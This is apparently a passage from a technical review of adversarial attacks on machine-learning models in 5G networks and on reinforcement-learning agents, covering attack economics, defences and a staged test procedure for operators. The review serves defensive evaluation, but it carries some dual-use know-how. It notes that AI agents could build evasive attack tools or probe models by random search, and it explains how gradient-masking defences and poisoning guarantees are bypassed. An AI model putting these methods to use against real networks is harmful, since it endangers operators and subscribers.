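Much of the evidence about real attackers comes from 2022 and 2023, when a person usually had to write and adapt the tools. AI agents could now do some of that work, which might make both guesses and break-ins easier.

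If agents make it cheaper to break into networks, fewer attackers will have to guess about a machine-learning model, because a break-in is one way to get a better view of it. But cheaper attacks on computers and networks wouldn't by themselves show that criminals had started to craft misleading inputs for these models.

In the earlier example, a guess cost €20 and a break-in €50,000. If agents made both ten times cheaper, the target value above which guessing pays would fall from €200 to €20, and the value above which breaking in is the better choice would fall from about €62,500 to about €6,250. Attackers would start guessing against less valuable targets, and some operators who now expect only guesses would face attackers who can see the model's output. If good security practice kept the price of a break-in high, only guessing would become cheaper.

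Agents could also help with attacks on the models themselves. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* quotes a comment that the expensive part of cybercrime is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. AI agents are good at writing software, so they could help build such a tool. An agent could also read technical papers to work out which features a model probably uses, or run a random search against a public interface.

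An agent on a subscriber's phone still could not see the operator's model directly, but it could make it easier to measure the network's response over time. A simple script could already compare download speeds with and without junk traffic. An agent could also design the test, notice when the network was unusually busy, and try another feature if the first had no effect. Operators who rely on the network's response being too complex for an attacker to learn from should test that assumption with an agent.

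## Which defences work, and how should they be tested?

The most dependable defence against a guessing subscriber is a model that uses no inputs the subscriber can change. If the model needs such inputs, the operator can check them against independent measurements or train the model on altered examples. But checks take time and money, and training protects mainly against the changes the operator anticipated. Test results are easy to misread, because a defended model can withstand one attack and fail completely against another with the same budget.

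### The price of hardening

An operator gains little from a defence that stops a rare attack but makes the model worse every day. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance before and after hardening, using the same unaltered data:

$$T = \frac{P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{after}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the defence doesn't reduce accuracy. If accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, the ratio would be 1.25. The ratio doesn't measure whether the defence stops the attack, so that needs a separate test.

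Some defences do more harm than the attacks. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, a highway-driving agent largely withstood attacks without any defence, but two of the defences distorted its observations and substantially lowered its score.

Apruzzese and colleagues tested three defences on their 5G models:

| Model's task | Defence | Ratio | Stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
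| Prioritise connections | Defensive distillation | 0.97 | No |
| Predict signal quality from other measurements | Adversarial training | 1.01 | Yes |
| Predict signal quality from other measurements | Removing the attacked features | 1.00 to 1.01 | Yes |

Defensive distillation trains a second model to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. This can make attacks harder to calculate, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who pads their traffic at random. The paper describes the 0.97 as the ratio of the original model's accuracy to the new one's, but the original was 99% accurate, so the new one would have to be 102% accurate. The figure may refer to the F1 score, which would have risen from 0.81 to about 0.84.

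For adversarial training, the researchers altered 5% of the training data at every attack strength and retrained the model on the original data plus the altered copies. A ratio of 1.01 means accuracy fell from 95% to about 94%. The defence worked against all four attacks, though two (extra packets alone and extra bytes alone) had done no damage before the retraining.

Both successful defences depended on predicting the attack. The researchers built a separate hardened model for each attack, and they don't report how well a model trained on false signal strengths performs against extra traffic. With feature removal, the operator can avoid having to predict attacks by removing every feature that a phone can influence, which here means at least five of the 16. The researchers didn't test a model with all of those features removed, so how this would affect the model's performance is unknown.

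### Inputs that a subscriber can't change

The sixth 5G model, which assigns devices to service classes, is the best example of this approach. It relies mostly on settings that only the operator can change, such as the longest delay that a service can tolerate. Apruzzese and colleagues tried every combination of day and hour, the two features a subscriber controls, and none changed the model's output. They call the model "secure-by-design", but only against outsiders, because an employee with access to the settings could still make it misclassify devices.

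The model also classified every unaltered example correctly, which suggests that the task is easy and that a fixed rule might do it just as well. Harder tasks may depend on information that only the phone can supply. For example, a base station needs to know roughly where the phones are to share out power sensibly.

An operator can decide whether to keep each feature that phones can change by testing the model without it. If the model performs almost as well, the operator should leave the feature out. If performance drops sharply, the operator has to keep the feature and needs another way to check its value.

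A base station could check a phone's reported position by timing its signal. Radio signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the timing would have to be accurate to a fraction of a microsecond to detect a position misreported by 300 metres. Even then, a modified phone could transmit slightly late to appear further away, which was the attacker's aim in the power test.

Apruzzese and colleagues agree that verifying positions would stop that attack, but they warn that such checks take a lot of resources, that attackers can break some of them, and that the extra work may cancel out the benefit of using machine learning. They assume that the network trusts the phone's signal-quality reports, because checking them would cause the delays that the prediction is supposed to avoid.

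Checks also produce false alarms. The detector in the Rogue Cell study, which compares each cell's reports with those of other cells, wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine reports. If a similar check covered 100,000 phones, ten of which were sending false reports, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 phones. Even if it also caught all ten, about 99% of the flagged phones would be false alarms. The operator would do better to replace a suspicious value with its own rough estimate than to disconnect the phone.

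### Can a simpler model defend itself?

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* tests about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection, none with an explicit defence. The networks had one to five hidden layers and used 12 to 123 features. Small networks were harder to fool. The best configuration had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.

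The study then compared this small network with adversarially trained four- and five-layer networks that used all 123 features. Attacks that could shift each feature by half a standard deviation succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network and more than 50% of the time against the larger ReLU networks. The small network trained in about eight seconds and had an F1 score of 0.995 on normal traffic.

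Part of this advantage is probably real, because an attacker with a fixed budget per feature can do less with 30 features than with 123. (Going down to 12 made some networks easier to fool, since each remaining feature mattered more.)

But the study attributes ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative values, which gives a gradient-based attack less information about how to change the input. This is a warning sign, because *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* bypassed several defences that had only made gradients less useful. The harmful changes may still exist, and an attacker could look for them by trial and error or by computing them on a copy of the network that uses a smoother activation function. The study tested only gradient attacks, although it describes blind changes as the more practical threat to intrusion detectors.

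It also chose the features that best predicted the type of traffic, regardless of whether an intruder could change them. A model that uses 30 features an intruder controls could be less secure than one that uses 123 features mostly outside the intruder's control.

### Outvoting poisoned data

Another defence limits the damage from poisoning by dividing the training data among several models and letting them vote. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. Each example goes to exactly one model, so a poisoned example can corrupt at most one vote. If all the models would otherwise agree, a vote of 15 models withstands seven poisoned examples, and a vote of 500 withstands 249.

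Using more models leaves less training data for each. Losada and colleagues used a standard set of 50,000 training photographs, so each of 15 models learned from about 3,300 and each of 500 models from only 100. Accuracy was just over 80% with 15 models and about 50% with 500. They chose 15 and then poisoned between 5% and 40% of the photographs. The attack caused the intended error less than 1% of the time when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, and 28% of the time at 40%. Even 5% is 2,500 photographs, far more than the seven that the vote is guaranteed to survive, so the guarantee does not cover these results.

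Strengthening the defence by training 500 models instead of 15 used over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%. The paper doesn't report how much energy a single undefended model would use, so it doesn't show how much energy the defence adds overall. For one training run, 200 watt-hours is little, about as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in 20 hours, but an operator might retrain many models every day. The study didn't use network data or test whether the method is fast enough for a network controller.

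An operator could also divide the data by subscriber instead of by example. The padded-traffic attacker's six devices could then corrupt at most six of 15 models, and the other nine could outvote them if those nine agreed. None of these studies tested that version, and an attacker could respond by buying more subscriptions.

### Agents that survive one attack and fail another

For agents that act repeatedly, the main problem is knowing whether a defence has worked. Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence called SA-PPO, which penalises an agent during training if a small change in its observation can cause a large change in its behaviour:

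$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \kappa \max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\big)$$

$D$ measures how much the agent's behaviour differs between the true observation $s$ and the false one $\tilde{s}$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. A standard one-step attack maximises the same kind of difference, so the agent has in effect trained for that attack.

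Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 SA-PPO agents for each simulated robot and found that most held up better than ordinary agents. None of the attacks in that comparison planned ahead. Sun and colleagues later tested defended agents on Ant, the four-legged robot, with planning attacks as well:

| Agent | No attack | One-step: largest change in action | One-step: robust Sarsa | Planning: SA-RL | Planning: PA-AD |
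|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Testing with only one-step attacks would have suggested that an agent trained with SA-PPO kept at least 79% of its reward. PA-AD, which plans what to make the agent do and then calculates a false observation to cause it, pushed the reward below zero. The defence still helped somewhat, since the same attack cut an undefended agent's reward to −2,580.

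The other two agents trained against planners. ATLA training alternates between improving an SA-RL attacker and improving the agent it attacks, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker. Training against one planner doesn't guarantee protection against another. Under PA-AD, ATLA kept only 4% of its reward, while PA-ATLA kept 55%, by far the best result in that column. But on the Hopper robot, PA-ATLA scored 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under SA-RL, which it hadn't trained against.

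Testing a single defended agent also reveals little about the defence in general. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports an SA-PPO agent for Ant that scored 5,367 without an attack and 2,355 under PA-AD, with the same attack budget that had earlier produced a score of −1,296. PA-ATLA did worse in a later test. In *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), PA-AD cut the reward of a PA-ATLA agent on the Walker robot from 2,548 to 298, though with a budget 50% larger than in the original tests.

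Test results also depend on how the attacker is trained. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a defended Walker agent that scored 4,323 without an attack and 3,967 under PA-AD. When the attacker learned with a different algorithm, the average score fell to 281. Scores varied widely around that average, but the PA-AD test had clearly missed a serious weakness.

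### Hundreds of attackers per agent

Andam and colleagues tested whether the best attack settings carry over from one agent to another by training PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. The lists of the strongest 5% of attackers for each defence, about 22 per list, overlapped little. An evaluator who tuned an attack against one defence and reused it on another would probably overestimate the second defence.

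The average result can also be misleading. Suppose agent A scores 4,000 against 95 attackers and 0 against five, while agent B scores 3,000 against all 100. Agent A has the better mean and median, but an attacker who finds one of the five effective attacks can reduce its score to 0. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. Here, the average over the worst 5% is 0 for A and 3,000 for B.

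In their tests, planning attacks did not always do the most damage. They compared the six defences on three robots, and the one-step robust Sarsa attack did the most damage in ten of the 18 cases. On Walker, it cut PA-ATLA's reward from 5,781 to 1,624, while PA-AD cut it only to 3,737. A planning attack can always make the same changes as a one-step attack, so the search must have missed the best plan in those ten cases. Evaluators still need both kinds of attack, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and the main comparison didn't include Ant, where planning had made the most difference.

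Advis, the defence that Andam and colleagues propose, had the best worst-case score on all three robots. It estimates how much harm an attack could do from data that the agent collects in normal training, so it doesn't require training an attacker. Without an attack, however, it scored 2,600 on Hopper, while the other five defences scored between 3,106 and 3,555. The researchers used the same full set of attacks to choose the best version of each defence and to evaluate it, so all the scores may be somewhat too high.

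Testing one defence on one robot took Andam and colleagues about 1,382 processor-hours, or a day and a half on a 36-core machine. A smaller search can be a useful start. When they tried only 56 random combinations of settings for robust Sarsa instead of all 432, the strongest attacks were almost as strong as the best from the full search.

### When a proof can replace an attack

A proof that no false observation within the budget can change any of an agent's actions covers every attacker limited to that budget, including those who plan ahead and those who use methods nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues' defence let them prove this for over 98% of an agent's actions in the Atari game BankHeist, with a budget of one brightness step. When Sun and colleagues attacked the agent with PA-AD, its score stayed at 1,237. In RoadRunner, where the proof covered only about 47% of actions, PA-AD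 cut the score from 46,440 to 38,652. Both agents played simplified versions of the games, which makes robust training easier.

Such a proof doesn't cover larger changes. Another defended RoadRunner agent scored 38,214 under PA-AD when the attack was limited to one brightness step, and 1,366 when it was limited to three. Proofs are therefore less useful against a guessing subscriber, who has no reason to keep changes small. Apruzzese and colleagues left out defences of this kind for that reason, and because the defences were designed for images.

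### A test procedure

An operator could test a defended model in five steps, starting with the cheapest attacks:

1. **Fix the threat model.** List the features a device can change, directly or as a side effect, and the range of possible values. Write down what the attacker can observe, and whether the model retrains on their data.
2. **Make blind changes.** Alter those features at random, including by large amounts and on several devices at once. Make some changes that imitate ordinary faults, to see whether an attacker adds anything.
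3. **Run one-step attacks.** Give the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence, and try several measures of harm. Include random search, in case the defence has only hidden the gradients.
4. **Run planning attacks.** Train many attackers from scratch against the defended model, with different algorithms and settings, and report the worst results. If the model retrains, let them plan over many updates. This step is unnecessary for a fixed classifier that handles unrelated inputs.
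5. **Measure harm to the whole system.** In every test, record other users' service as well as the model's errors. Repeat the measurements without an attack to find out what the defence costs.

A failure in step 3 or 4 shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the model secret. A subscriber's attack might still fail, so people disagree about how much weight to give worst-case tests.

A pass supports a different claim at each level:

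| Test passed | What the operator may claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Changes chosen in the same way rarely do more than the stated harm | A kind of change that nobody tried, or an attacker with feedback |
| One-step attacks | The methods tried found no single change within the limits that does more harm | A better search, or an attacker who plans |
| Planning attacks | None of the attackers trained, in the stated number and variety, did more harm | A plan that the search missed |
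| Proof | No change within the budget alters the output | Larger changes |

If 300 random changes all fail, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such blind changes would succeed. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who tried a different change on each of 100 phones would have a 63% chance that at least one worked.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one successful attack can disprove a guarantee but not a claim such as "90% accurate under attack", which already allows for failures. To look for weak spots behind such averages, they gave wrong labels to 1% of a model's training images, choosing ones the model was likely to find difficult. A standard attack on the adversarially trained model succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. When the model had learned a mislabelled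 image's wrong label, a small change to the image brought back the original label 91% of the time. These images were unusual by design, so the 91% doesn't apply to ordinary ones, but it shows how far the weakest cases can be from the average.

Passing any of these tests supports a claim about service only if the operator has also measured service. In the power-sharing test, other users lost capacity even though the model made no errors on the positions it received.
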